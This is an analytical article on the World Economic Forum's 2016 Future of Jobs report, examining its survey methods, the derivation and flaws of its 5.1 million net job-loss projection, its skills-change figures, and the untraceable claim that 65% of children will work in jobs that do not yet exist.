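# The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report of 2016

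## What was the report, and why did it speak of a Fourth Industrial Revolution?

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) forecasts how work would change between 2015 and 2020, based on a survey of 371 employers, most of them very large. The report, released on 18 January 2016, was the first in a series. Most of the attention went to its projection of a net loss of just over 5 million jobs across 15 economies, with 7.1 million lost and 2 million gained. Most of the text, though, covers the trends that employers thought would reshape their industries and the effects of those trends on jobs and skills.

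The Forum is a Swiss non-profit organisation that the economist Klaus Schwab founded in 1971 and that large companies pay to join. Its best-known event is the annual meeting in Davos, where executives meet politicians, academics and journalists. The World Economic Forum (2016) announced that more than 40 heads of state and government and some 2,500 leaders from business and society would attend the meeting of 20–23 January 2016, whose theme was "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". A writer for Fortune (2016) complained that Davos themes had usually been too vague to mean anything, citing "Resilient Dynamism" from 2013. This time Schwab had written a book to explain the theme, and the jobs report, which came out two days before the meeting, included "the Fourth Industrial Revolution" in its subtitle.

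Three members of the Forum's staff produced the report. Till Leopold led the project, Vesselina Ratcheva analysed the data and Saadia Zahidi headed the Forum's work on employment and gender. Adecco Group and ManpowerGroup, which supply workers to other firms, and Mercer, a human resources consultancy, gave the survey particular support. Jeffrey Joerres, formerly ManpowerGroup's executive chairman, chaired one of the two expert councils that helped to shape the research. All three companies sell services that employers need more of when jobs and skills change fast. That is a reason to read the report's advice with some care, though it is not evidence that anyone distorted the figures.

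### Schwab's case and its critics

Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, counted three earlier revolutions. In the first, from about 1760 to around 1840, steam engines and railways brought in mechanical production. In the second, from the late 19th century into the early 20th, electricity and the assembly line made mass production possible. The third began in the 1960s with semiconductors and mainframe computers and continued through the personal computer and the internet. Schwab dated the start of the fourth to around the turn of this century. It builds on digital technology, above all the mobile internet, small cheap sensors and artificial intelligence (AI). But Schwab thought it was the fusion of technologies that set it apart, with advances in computing, genetics, nanotechnology, 3D printing and other fields reinforcing one another.

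Schwab knew that many people saw only a later stage of the third revolution, and he gave three reasons for disagreeing. Change is now exponential, he argued, because each new technology helps produce the next. It is also broader and deeper, since many technologies are altering the economy, society and even people's identity at once. And it transforms entire systems, within and across countries, companies and industries.

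Schwab's evidence is mixed. He noted that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe while the internet spread across the world in under a decade, but also that some 4 billion people, more than half the world, still had no internet access. To show scale, he compared the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. Both groups had revenues of roughly $250 billion, but the Detroit companies had 1.2 million employees and the Silicon Valley companies 137,000, not counting workers at their suppliers. A technological revolution ought to raise productivity growth, yet growth in American output per hour had slowed from 2.6% a year between 2000 and 2007 to 1.3% between 2007 and 2014. Schwab replied that official statistics miss the value of free digital services and that the big gains were still to come. Both replies may be right, but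 nobody could check the second one in 2016.

The promoters of Germany's "Industrie 4.0" had already described it as a fourth industrial revolution, after mechanisation, electricity and information technology. The physicist Henning Kagermann, the AI professor Wolfgang Wahlster and the research ministry official Wolf-Dieter Lukas presented it at the Hannover trade fair in April 2011 as a vision of factories in which machines, parts and warehouses exchange data and largely control themselves. Schwab acknowledged the German idea but argued that his own was much wider, because it included gene sequencing, renewable energy and quantum computing as well as smart factories.

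The influence may also have run from the Forum to Germany. In *The Vision of "Industrie 4.0" in the Making*, Pfeiffer (2017) analysed more than 220 publications. She pointed out that the Forum had launched three manufacturing initiatives in January 2011, three months before the Hannover fair, with participants from Volkswagen, Bosch and Daimler. She concluded that economic worries after the financial crisis drove the talk of revolution more than new technology did. The dates fit her reading, but they do not prove that the Forum's projects led to the German one.

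Jeremy Rifkin objected to the theme before the Davos meeting began. He had written *The Third Industrial Revolution*, so he had a stake in how the revolutions were numbered. Rifkin (2016), in *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires with its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, accepted most of the changes that Schwab described but rejected the label. Digital technology turns sounds, images, machines and genes into information that networks can move and recombine. In his view, the third revolution had therefore been blurring the lines between the physical, digital and biological worlds for decades. He argued that the speed, scope and systemic impact of the changes were not new either, because computer chips had long been doubling in capacity while their cost halved, and the music, television and news industries had already been through the upheaval. He added that the first industrial revolution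 had turned a farming society into an industrial one in less than four decades, and that nobody would split it into two revolutions because of that speed.

The two men disagreed about what makes a revolution. Rifkin held that new forms of communication, energy and transport must arrive together, as the telegraph, coal and the railway did in the 19th century. Schwab had no comparable test, and his three reasons don't establish how much faster or broader change must become before a new revolution has begun. Rifkin's argument is stronger on this point, but his test also has a weakness. Under it, even a very large advance in AI could count as part of the third revolution because AI runs on digital computers.

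The choice of label matters for a jobs forecast because it bears on how far forecasters can rely on past experience. Decades of experience with office computers and factory robots are a better guide to what happens to workers if the changes under way in 2015 continued the digital revolution than if they broke with it.

Elizabeth Garbee challenged the phrase in Slate's *The World Economic Forum Is Wrong. This Isn't the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016). She traced it to a 1940 text by Albert Carr, who applied it to modern communications. Others then applied it to atomic energy in 1948, electronics in 1955, computers in the 1970s and information in 1984. She was also unimpressed by exponential growth, because anything that grows by a constant fraction grows exponentially. She allowed that the risk to white-collar jobs as well as manual ones might be an exception to the pattern.

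The South African education scholar Ian Moll later published a more detailed critique, *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'* (Moll, 2023). He went through more than 320 websites and some 150 articles, listed the technologies that people assigned to the fourth revolution, and looked up their histories. AI research dates from the 1950s. The first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961. The Internet of Things, meaning machines and objects that exchange data over a network, goes back at least to a drinks machine that staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up in the early 1980s. Moll concluded that all of these were gradual developments of the third revolution. Their early origins do not quite prove his case, since steam engines were pumping water out of mines decades before the first industrial revolution began around 1760.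 His judgement on AI is also dated, because he finished the article in 2022, before the large advances of the following four years.

### Who answered the survey

Schwab introduced the theme in an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015. The employers had already answered the Forum's online questionnaire in the first half of that year.

The Forum targeted 2,450 companies for its survey. They included the 100 largest global employers in each industry sector, the 50 largest national employers in each target country, and some smaller, fast-growing firms found through the Forum's own network. Of these, 371 (about 15%) replied. Nearly half of the people who filled in the questionnaire were chief human resources officers, and another third were board members or top managers. A company could answer for several occupations in several places, so the replies yielded 1,346 data points, each about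 one occupation in one location.

The answers covered nine broad industries, from energy and healthcare to professional services, and 13 countries: Australia, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two regional groups, one of four members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and one of four Gulf states, brought the number of "economies" to 15. The report dropped Russia, South Korea, Nigeria, Egypt, Argentina and Colombia because too few companies there replied.

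The World Economic Forum's press release *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) stressed that the economies the report covered held 65% of the global workforce, or about 1.86 billion people. The companies that replied employed 13.5 million people, roughly 0.7% of those workers.

The survey covered few ordinary small firms. About a sixth of the companies had 500 employees or fewer, but these were high-growth firms. The survey also left out informal work, which is a serious gap in poorer countries. The World Bank estimated that roughly half of the world's working population was in small farming or in low-productivity self-employment such as street vending. Some state-owned companies took part, but too few government departments did for the Forum to use their answers, and its business databases did not list employers such as public hospitals.

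Leopold, Ratcheva and Zahidi set out these limits in an appendix and warned readers against treating the findings as representative of whole countries or industries. The low response rate may also have skewed the results, because companies already planning for big changes had more reason to answer the questionnaire than companies that expected none.

### What the employers expected

The questionnaire listed 18 "drivers of change", nine of them technological and nine demographic or socio-economic. Respondents chose the three they thought would matter most to their industry by 2020. The table shows those choices alongside the effect respondents expected each driver to have on employment. The Forum expressed that effect as a compound growth rate, the steady rate of growth or decline that would produce the expected change between 2015 and 2020.

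| Driver of change | Type | Named as a top trend | Expected effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible work and changing work environments | Socio-economic | 44% | +1.63% |
| Mobile internet and cloud technology | Technological | 34% | +2.47% |
| Computing power and Big Data | Technological | 26% | +2.95% |
| Rising middle class in emerging markets | Socio-economic | 23% | +3.13% |
| Climate change and natural resources | Socio-economic | 23% | +1.85% |
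| New energy supplies and technologies | Technological | 22% | +2.13% |
| Geopolitical volatility | Socio-economic | 21% | −2.69% |
| Consumer concerns about ethics and privacy | Socio-economic | 16% | +1.32% |
| Longevity and ageing societies | Socio-economic | 14% | −0.65% |
| Internet of Things | Technological | 14% | +2.27% |
| Young populations in emerging markets | Socio-economic | 13% | +5.16% |
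| Women's economic power and aspirations | Socio-economic | 12% | +4.04% |
| Sharing economy and crowdsourcing | Technological | 12% | +1.43% |
| Robotics and autonomous transport | Technological | 9% | +1.36% |
| Rapid urbanisation | Socio-economic | 8% | +3.10% |
| AI and machine learning | Technological | 7% | −1.56% |
| Advanced manufacturing and 3D printing | Technological | 6% | −0.36% |
| Advanced materials, biotechnology and genomics | Technological | 6% | +3.08% |

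The ranking fits the report's title rather badly. In the preface, Schwab and his colleague Richard Samans illustrated the new revolution with genetics, AI, robotics, nanotechnology, 3D printing and biotechnology. Employers put those fields in the bottom four places among the technological drivers. They chose the mobile internet, the cloud and data processing in large numbers, and these look much more like Rifkin's maturing digital revolution. Even in information and communication technology, only 6% of respondents named AI, compared with 16% in the industry group that includes carmakers, airlines and logistics firms.

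Schwab could fairly reply that the question covered only the years to 2020, and that respondents expected AI, robotics and biotechnology to start affecting their industries in 2018 at the earliest. These technologies could rank low over five years and still have a large effect over twenty.

How much weight employers gave to technology overall depends on how flexible work is classified. In *What is the future of your job?*, Zahidi and Leopold described the socio-economic drivers as having "nearly equivalent impact" to the technological ones. The shares of employers choosing each driver add up to 174 percentage points for the socio-economic group and 136 for the technological group. But the Forum classed flexible work as socio-economic while defining it as work that new technologies make possible, such as remote working and teleconferencing. If it is counted as technological, technology leads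 by 180 to 130.

Employers expected the strongest job growth from young populations in emerging markets and from women's rising economic power. They linked the largest decline to geopolitical volatility, well above the decline they linked to AI. The average across all 18 drivers was growth of 1.73%, in contrast with the projected loss of millions of jobs, which came from a separate calculation by type of occupation.

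Employers who cited robotics expected a net gain in jobs, with strong growth in architecture and engineering (+4.49%) and only a slight fall in manufacturing and production (−0.83%). They saw robots mainly as machines that engineers would have to design and run. Employers who cited AI expected a net loss, including in areas such as education, law, and business and finance. The AI result deserves little confidence, however, because only 7% of the 371 companies, or about 26, cited AI.

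Leopold, Ratcheva and Zahidi concluded from these answers that employers took a negative view of AI's effect on jobs but did not believe the technology would be advanced enough by 2020 to affect global employment widely. In the press release, Zahidi described the coming disruption as "about much more than simply automation".

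## How did survey answers become 7.1 million lost jobs?

Employers in the survey described occupations in their own companies and gave the relative change in employment they expected for each between 2015 and 2020. They did not estimate how many jobs the world would gain or lose. The Forum's staff averaged their answers for broad groups of occupations and multiplied the averages by official counts of workers. That gave 7.1 million jobs lost and 2 million gained, a net loss of 5.1 million.

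### From percentages to jobs

The questionnaire covered about 350 occupations, using a shortened version of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational classification. The 1,346 data points averaged fewer than four per occupation and were concentrated in a few large or strategically important ones. Estimates for the rest would have been unreliable, so the World Economic Forum mostly published results for job families, broad groups such as Office and Administrative or Computer and Mathematical.

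Each job family's rate is an average of the rates for its occupations, weighted by the number of times employers mentioned each one. Suppose three employers expected a 6% fall in the number of secretaries and one expected a 2% fall in filing clerks. Their combined rate would be −5%. The Forum defended these weights on the "simplifying assumption" that occupations with more mentions also employ more people. That assumption is shaky because the Forum asked employers about specialist jobs that are crucial to a company as well as jobs that employ large numbers.

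To estimate the size of each job family, the Forum converted employment data from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, to the O*NET groups. It then multiplied the number of workers in each family by that family's rate. The largest loss was in office and administrative jobs, where 96.928 million workers times −4.91% gives a loss of 4.759 million jobs. The table shows all 12 families for which the Forum published a result. The report's table of rates omits the legal and education families, so their rates, shown in brackets, are the published job change divided by the number of workers.

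| Job family | Workers (thousands) | Rate | Change in jobs (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and Administrative | 96,928 | −4.91% | −4,759 |
| Manufacturing and Production | 98,723 | −1.63% | −1,609 |
| Construction and Extraction | 53,404 | −0.93% | −497 |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports and Media | 14,628 | −1.03% | −151 |
| Legal | 6,550 | (−1.66%) | −109 |
| Installation and Maintenance | 26,887 | −0.15% | −40 |
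| Education and Training | 14,659 | (+0.45%) | +66 |
| Sales and Related | 65,787 | +0.46% | +303 |
| Architecture and Engineering | 12,511 | +2.71% | +339 |
| Computer and Mathematical | 12,605 | +3.21% | +405 |
| Management | 42,838 | +0.97% | +416 |
| Business and Financial Operations | 70,282 | +0.70% | +492 |

The losses add up to 7.165 million, the gains to 2.021 million and the net loss to 5.144 million. The press release put the gains at 2.1 million, which doesn't match the table. Office and administrative work accounts for two thirds of the losses. The other 11 job families have a combined net loss of only 385,000 jobs.

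Computing and engineering account for only about 744,000 of the 2 million new jobs, although the World Economic Forum's executive summary placed the 2 million in those two job families. Business and finance gains the most jobs despite its low growth rate, because 70 million people work in it.

### Why office jobs fell the most

The report attributes the decline in office work to a "perfect storm" of technologies, naming the mobile internet, cloud computing, Big Data and the Internet of Things. Its main example is customer service, where the Forum expected roles to become obsolete as companies used mobile technology to monitor service quality online. Employers in five industry groups, including energy, financial services and professional services, expected major redundancies in office functions.

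The rates for individual drivers of change only partly fit this explanation. Employers who cited mobile internet and cloud technology expected office employment to fall by 5.82%, and those who cited Big Data expected a fall of 6.06%. But employers expected larger falls when they cited rapid urbanisation (6.36%), climate change (6.67%) or geopolitical volatility (9.72%). The Forum suggested that resource efficiency weakens the case for a large office staff, which is a thin explanation for such a large effect. Perhaps most respondents expected office work to shrink, whichever trends they had chosen. AI is not among the nine drivers listed for this job family.

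Employers also expected office roles to be among the hardest to fill by 2020. The Forum guessed that this was because people would avoid a shrinking field and the remaining jobs would need very different skills. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, companies could have lost many of these jobs by not replacing people who left, without dismissing anyone.

### The split between women and men

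To divide the losses by sex, the Forum applied each job family's current share of women to its gains and losses. Respondents reported that women held 54% of office and administrative jobs but only 20% of manufacturing jobs, 23% of computing jobs and 11% of engineering jobs. On this basis, women would lose a net 2.45 million jobs (48% of the total net loss) and men 2.65 million (52%).

The losses would be split almost evenly between men and women, but men would gain more jobs. Men would lose nearly 4 million jobs and gain 1.4 million, or about three lost for every one gained. Women would lose 3 million and gain 0.55 million, or more than five lost for every one gained. Since women made up less than half of the workforce, the Forum concluded that the gender gap in employment would widen.

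Office work accounts for most of this result too. Multiplying its 4.759 million losses by 54% gives about 2.6 million, or roughly 85% of the jobs women would lose. The calculation also assumes that employers would cut women's and men's jobs in proportion to their numbers in each family. A company that automated its customer service desk but kept its office managers could easily produce a different split.

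The Forum added that men would gain nearly one job in computing or engineering for every four they lost, while women would gain one for every 20 they lost. Those ratios are correct only if "lost" means the net loss. If all lost jobs are counted, as in the ratios of three and five, men would gain about one such job for every six or seven lost and women one for every 23, which is still a large disadvantage for women.

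### One year or five?

The biggest problem with the total is the meaning of the rates. The Forum labelled them compound growth rates for 2015–2020, and its appendix explains them with the definition of a compound annual growth rate. At an annual decline of 4.91%, 96.9 million office workers would fall to 75.4 million after five years, a loss of 21.6 million. The same calculation for all 12 job families gives 33.3 million jobs lost, 10.4 million gained and a net loss of 22.8 million.

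The Forum applied each rate only once. Either the rates are total changes over five years and the appendix describes them wrongly, or the net loss of 5.1 million jobs covers a single year.

Some of the labels support the five-year reading. The report's chart of industries calls the same kind of figure "Expected change in employment, 2015–2020", and the industry profiles use a similar heading. But the guide to those profiles again describes the figures as compound growth rates.

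Many of the rates are also suspiciously round. The country profiles give exactly 5.00% for two Indian industries, and −5.00% and −6.00% for two Brazilian ones. A compound rate of exactly 5.00% a year requires a five-year rise of 27.6%, and it would be odd for employers' answers to average that in two industries. Simple averages of answers such as 0%, 5% and 10% would often be round. The Forum may therefore never have converted the answers to annual rates.

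The report's wording, however, suggests that the figure is an annual rate. It describes growth in computing jobs as "very high", but 3.21% over five years is only about 0.6% a year. An annual rate of 3.21% would mean growth of 17% by 2020.

The five-year reading seems more likely, partly because the Forum would probably have noticed a forecast that more than a fifth of office jobs would disappear. But the appendix contradicts this reading, and if the appendix is right, the net loss should be more than four times the published figure.

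### Which workers are in the count?

The 15 economies had 1.86 billion workers. China had the most, 770 million, but the Forum noted in brackets that it had no comparable occupational data for them. The 19 job families in its workforce chart add up to 1.08 billion workers, close to the 1.09 billion outside China, so the projection for "15 economies" appears to exclude China.

India is a stranger case. The report's country profiles give the number of workers in each job family for every economy except China and India. For management, sales, engineering, maintenance and the arts, the 13 remaining economies add up almost exactly to the totals that the Forum used, which leaves no room for any Indian workers. For some other families, the Forum's totals are higher by round numbers:

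- 53.0 million in manufacturing
- 46.5 million in business, finance and law
- 29.0 million in office work
- 20.0 million in construction

These extra workers are presumably Indian, which would mean the Forum included Indians in the three job families with the largest losses but left them out of several growing ones. At the published rates, the extra workers account for about 2.1 million of the 5.1 million net loss. Indian employers were among the most optimistic in the survey, expecting growth in five of the six industries in the country's profile.

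Two of the regional figures are also rough. The Forum based its workforce estimate for Southeast Asia on Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, although its survey group for the region was Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It based its estimate for the Gulf states on Saudi Arabia alone.

Seven job families have no projection at all. They contain about 562 million people, more than half of the 1.08 billion:

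- farming, fishing and forestry (264 million)
- hospitality and food (90 million)
- transportation and logistics (80 million)
- personal care and service (55 million)
- community, social and protective services (39 million)
- healthcare practitioners (19 million)
- life, physical and social sciences (16 million)

These gaps arose partly because the survey covered large companies, few of which employ many farmers or carers. The Forum acknowledged that it had little data on personal care and saw reasons to expect growth there. In effect, though, the total treats employment in all seven job families as unchanged. Average growth of just over 0.9% across those families would have cancelled the entire net loss.

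Transport alone could have changed the total substantially. Carmakers, airlines and logistics firms expected their transportation and logistics jobs to grow by 3.13%. Applied to all 80 million workers in that job family, this rate would add 2.5 million jobs and cut the net loss to about 2.7 million. This calculation shows how much the total depends on which job families the Forum could estimate, but it isn't a better forecast, because those firms don't represent every lorry driver and warehouse worker.

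The projected net loss of 5.1 million jobs is only about 0.5% of the 1.08 billion workers counted, or 1% of the 516 million in the 12 job families with projections. An average error of one percentage point in those families' projected rates would be as large as the net loss.

### Why most industries expected growth

Employers in eight of the nine industry groups expected employment to rise, by amounts ranging from 0.61% in basic industry and infrastructure to 2.91% in information and communication technology. Healthcare employers expected a 0.37% fall. These forecasts, like the +1.73% average across the drivers of change, seem inconsistent with a net loss of millions of jobs.

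The industry averages differ from the job total because they are weighted by responses rather than workers. A company's answer about data analysts can count as much in an industry average as its answer about clerks, but the office family has nearly eight times as many workers as the computing family and counts proportionally more in the job total. A simple average of the two families' rates is −0.85%, while the average weighted by workers is about −4%.

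Each industry profile also lists the four job families that respondents mentioned most often. Management appears in six of the nine lists and computing in four. Office and administrative work, which accounts for two thirds of the projected losses, appears in none. The tables do not give the number of answers behind the rate of −4.91% for office and administrative work, and the total depends heavily on that rate. At −2.5%, for example, the net loss would fall from 5.1 million to 2.8 million.

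The optimistic industry averages are still not a better guide to total employment. They ignore the size of occupations, which is a serious fault when a few of the largest ones are shrinking. The job total accounts for size but depends heavily on a single rate.

### What the press release added

In its appendix, the Forum said it had calculated absolute numbers only on an "illustrative" basis, to keep attention on how job families compared with one another. It hoped that its trend data would be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong". But in the press release, it put five million jobs in the headline and called its predictions "relatively conservative". Given the doubts about the rates and the missing workers, it had little basis for knowing whether the predictions were too low or too high.

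The press release also ranked countries by the number of jobs they would gain for each job lost. Southeast Asia came first with 3.72, followed by Mexico (3.06), the United Kingdom (2.91), the United States (1.37) and Turkey (1.14). The Forum expected net losses everywhere else.

These ratios cannot come from the calculation behind the 5.1 million. Applying the worldwide rates to the American workforce gives about 0.5 million jobs gained and 1.4 million lost, or 0.37 gained for each one lost. The Forum presumably used separate rates based on answers about each country. That would be sensible, but the country profiles show only whether each job family was growing, stable or declining, so readers cannot reproduce the ratios. It also contradicts the worldwide total, which includes a net loss of almost 0.9 million jobs in the United States, while according to the press release, the country gains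 jobs.

The profiles partly support the ranking. Employers in Mexico expected growth in five of six industries, and those in the United Kingdom in three of six, which fits the high ratios. The profile for Southeast Asia, which ranks first, has no employment forecast for any industry. India's profile is strongly positive, but the press release lists India among the countries with net losses.

The claim about healthcare is weaker still. According to the press release, healthcare would suffer the greatest negative impact on jobs, followed jointly by energy and financial services. Healthcare did have the lowest forecast, but the report classes −0.37% as "stable". Energy and financial services were both at +1.54%, so employers there expected growth. They didn't rank second-lowest either, because basic industry and infrastructure had a lower forecast.

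The sample makes any conclusion about healthcare doubtful. The percentages in the report suggest that only 10 to 12 healthcare companies answered. They mentioned manufacturing, life sciences, sales and personal care most often, and the typical occupations included chemical plant operators and biologists. These companies look more like drug and equipment makers than a health service. The report also has no projection for the healthcare practitioners job family, which includes doctors and nurses.

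## What did the report find about changing skills?

Employers expected 35% of the core skills in an average occupation to change between 2015 and 2020. This figure comes from two survey questions and, unlike the job total, does not depend on official counts of workers. Most of the doubt about it concerns what the answers mean.

### How the Forum measured change

For each occupation they described, respondents named the five skills that workers used most, once for 2015 and once for 2020. They chose from a list of 35 skills that the World Economic Forum had adapted from O*NET, or added their own. The list included reading comprehension, active listening, programming, negotiation and physical strength. A skill counted as stable if the respondent named it for both years.

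Suppose a retailer says that shop assistants in 2015 mostly use service orientation, active listening, oral expression, time management and physical strength. For 2020, the retailer keeps the first three and replaces the other two with persuasion and ICT literacy. Three of the five skills are stable, so skills stability is 60% and instability is 40%. The average instability of 35% is equivalent to changing 1.75 of the five skills.

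| Industry group | Core skills expected to change | Out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services and investors | 43% | 2.15 |
| Basic industry and infrastructure | 42% | 2.10 |
| Mobility (carmakers, airlines, logistics) | 39% | 1.95 |
| Information and communication technology | 35% | 1.75 |
| Professional services | 33% | 1.65 |
| Energy | 30% | 1.50 |
| Consumer | 30% | 1.50 |
| Healthcare | 29% | 1.45 |
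| Media, entertainment and information | 27% | 1.35 |

The top and bottom of the table differ by less than one skill. The Forum explained media's low figure by saying that the industry had already been through its upheaval, which is plausible.

Differences between jobs in the same industry could be larger. In basic industry and infrastructure, employers expected 56% of managers' core skills to change, but only 28% of construction and extraction workers'.

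The country profiles in the 2016 report have no skills figures, but the Forum released some later. Its *Close Skills Gaps to Prepare Africa's Workforce for Tomorrow's Jobs* (2017) gave 39% for South Africa, and The Jordan Times reported Forum figures of 41% for Turkey and 21% for the Gulf states. The Gulf figure needs particular caution because the percentages in the region's profile suggest that only nine or ten companies answered the survey.

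### What a change in the top five means

In the appendix, Leopold, Ratcheva and Zahidi conceded that a skill that workers still use may leave the top five because it has become relatively less important. The shop assistants in the example would presumably still lift boxes in 2020. Because the list has only five places, every new skill pushes out an old one, even when the job has simply become more demanding. The press release on South Africa left out this caveat and described 39% of core skills as becoming "wholly different".

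The three replied that even relative shifts "strongly imply substantial ongoing change" in what jobs require. The World Economic Forum also published data on demand for each family of skills across all jobs, which offers one way to test this claim.

| Skill family | Skills in family | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex problem solving | 1 | 36% | 36% |
| Social skills | 6 | 20% | 19% |
| Process skills, such as critical thinking | 3 | 18% | 18% |
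| Systems skills, such as decision-making | 2 | 16% | 17% |
| Cognitive abilities, such as creativity | 6 | 11% | 15% |
| Resource management skills | 4 | 14% | 13% |
| Technical skills | 6 | 14% | 12% |
| Content skills, such as ICT literacy | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Physical abilities | 2 | 5% | 4% |

Employers expected demand for skills to change little, with the largest change being a four-point rise in cognitive abilities. The Forum stressed that social skills would be in higher demand than narrow technical skills. The levels in the table support this, but employers expected demand for both to fall slightly.

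The Forum probably mislabelled these percentages as the share of jobs that need each skill family. The 2020 column adds up to 144%, so the average job would need skills from fewer than one and a half families. Respondents named five skills for a typical job, but most families contain fewer than five. If each percentage is instead the average share of jobs that need a single skill in the family, multiplying it by the number of skills in that family and adding the results gives about 510%, or roughly five skills per job, which matches the number respondents named. On this reading, up to 8% of jobs would need strength or dexterity in 2020, whereas the Forum put it at fewer than 5%.

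On this reading, a rise of four points in each of six cognitive abilities adds up to about a quarter of a skill per job, offset by small falls in other skill families. By rough comparison, the 35% figure means that respondents changed 1.75 skills per job. Since the overall mix of skill families shifted by only about a quarter of a skill, most of the changes either cancelled out between jobs or were swaps within a family, such as emotional intelligence for negotiation.

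Some of the cancelling looks real. Energy companies expected complex problem solving to fall from 49% to 38%, and the Forum suggested that technology would take over part of this work. Technology companies expected it to rise from 36% to 46%. A worker who has to learn something new gets no relief from the fact that someone in another industry needs it less. (The industry figures are not fully comparable with the overall ones. In all nine industries the 2020 figure for process skills is above the overall 18%, which would be impossible if the overall figure were an average of them.)

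But arbitrary answers would cancel out too. Someone choosing five skills from 35 may have little reason to prefer the fifth to the sixth, and a questionnaire about disruption encourages people to change something. The Forum published no equivalent figure for 2010–2015, so we can't tell whether 35% is a lot, and the figure doesn't support the Forum's claim that change was accelerating.

The measure could also miss real change because the skills on the list are broad. A software developer who had to learn a new programming language would still have "programming" on both lists.

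### Jobs that don't exist yet

The report's most widely repeated claim about skills was that 65% of children entering primary school would end up in completely new types of job. The figure did not come from the survey. The World Economic Forum attributed it to "one popular estimate" and used it in the introduction and again to argue for changes to education.

An endnote credits "Shift Happens" by Scott McLeod and Karl Fisch, which a post on MSPnet describes as a series of viral YouTube videos from 2007. The Forum relied on the same videos for a second "popular estimate", that nearly half of what students learn in the first year of a four-year technical degree is out of date by the time they graduate.

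The BBC looked for the origin of the 65% figure after several British politicians had used versions of it. According to *To back up claim that schools must change, DeVos cites made-up statistic* (2017), by the American education news site Chalkbeat, the BBC found that a 2011 book by Cathy Davidson, a professor at the City University of New York, had popularized the claim. Attempts to trace it to a study failed, and Davidson accepted this and stopped using the figure. Chalkbeat added that the videos the Forum cited don't seem to make that exact claim.

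The Forum should have known that the 65% figure was doubtful, because its own website had published a warning four months before the jobs report came out. The World Economic Forum's *Is the threat of robots taking jobs being overstated?* (2015) pointed out that people credited the figure to a 1999 US Department of Labor report that did not contain it, and that the figure's origin was unclear.

The World Economic Forum then dropped the hedging. It left the endnote out of its executive summary. In September 2016, its *How long will your skills last?* said that two thirds of children were "likely" to work in jobs that did not yet exist, without calling the figure an estimate or giving a source.

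The teacher and writer Benjamin Doxtdator argued in *How 'Jobs That Don't Exist Yet' Shape Educational 'Reinvention'* (2018) that the Forum had made matters worse, because its use of the "factoid" gave it legitimacy and carried it into national and local debates on education. MSPnet describes a chain of citations that supports this, in which IBM cited an article in Fortune, which cited the Forum, which cited the videos. To Vima's *65% of Today's Students Will Work in Jobs Yet to Exist* reported that speakers were still presenting the claim in 2025, at an event under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency.

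Talk of preparing students for jobs that don't exist yet is older than the number. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, summarised an article that traced it to a 1996 speech by Bill Clinton. One bolder version, in a video, claimed that 85% of the jobs of 2030 had not been invented. Chalkbeat's *How sometimes-overhyped claims about the future of work drive XQ* (2019) found no credible analysis behind the 85% figure, which was also far out of line with past trends.

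### The top 10 skills

The Forum's list of the "top 10 skills" for 2020 is better sourced. Alex Gray, a senior writer at the Forum, published it on the Forum's website in January 2016 to promote the report. The report's skills chapter ranks families of skills, but the World Economic Forum (2016) later credited the list to the same survey. The list is presumably based on how often respondents named each of the 35 skills across all occupations.

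Complex problem solving stays in first place, as Heritage College's *The 10 Skills You Need to Thrive in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* noted, while critical thinking moves up and negotiation moves down. Gray (2016), in *The 10 skills you need to thrive in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, also highlighted that creativity rises into the top three, emotional intelligence enters the list, and active listening drops out.

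The title makes the list sound like advice for everyone, which the survey does not support. Respondents expected complex problem solving, the top skill, to be a core skill in only 36% of jobs in 2020. Gray also gave the ranks without percentages, so readers could not tell whether the need for active listening had fallen a lot or hardly at all.

Gray explained the fall in negotiation by predicting that machines would begin to make decisions for people. Gray based this on a different Forum survey, in which respondents expected AI to be on a company's board by 2026.

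The World Economic Forum added to the confusion over these numbers when it wrote in a September article that more than a third of all jobs in 2020 would require creativity and critical thinking. In the report, that is the share requiring complex problem solving. The skill families that include creativity and critical thinking are at 15% and 18%.

### What later editions found

The Forum kept publishing a figure for skills instability, and it has gone up and down:

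| Edition | Core skills expected to change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 35% | 2015–2020 |
| 2018 | 42% | to 2022 |
| 2020 | 57% | next five years |
| 2023 | 44% | 2023–2027 |
| 2025 | 39% | next five years |

The figure for 2020 comes from a later report, the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report* (2023). The Forum attributed the high figure to the disruption of working life by COVID-19. The figure fell in both later editions, although AI tools were spreading quickly. The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) gave national figures ranging from 28% in Denmark to 48% in Egypt and Zimbabwe.

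These numbers are not directly comparable from year to year. In 2016 the World Economic Forum compared two lists of an occupation's five main skills. By 2023 it was analysing whether companies expected each skill to become more or less important, and it described the old 35% as a share of "workers' skills". Workers' skills differ from the skills an occupation requires, because a worker may already have a skill that the job has only just begun to require. The mix of countries also changed.

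All five figures are also employers' expectations, not measurements of how far skills had changed since the previous survey. The jump in 2020 suggests that the figures depend heavily on how unsettled employers felt when they answered.

The time frame could change too. Zahidi (2020), in *We need a global reskilling revolution*, used the 42% from the 2018 edition but wrote that the change would happen "in the next two years", as if all of the forecast change would occur in the remainder of the period.

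### Employers' plans for retraining

When the Forum asked companies in 2015 how they would respond, 65% put retraining their current employees among their top three strategies. Moving staff between roles came second at 39%, and 25% planned to work with educational institutions. 4% planned to invest in older workers, and 1% planned to work with trade unions.

Companies' retraining plans were only weakly related to how much change in skills their industry expected. Media companies expected the least change, and 77% of them planned retraining, compared with 67% in financial services, which expected the most. Some of these groups were small, so a few companies could have changed these percentages considerably.

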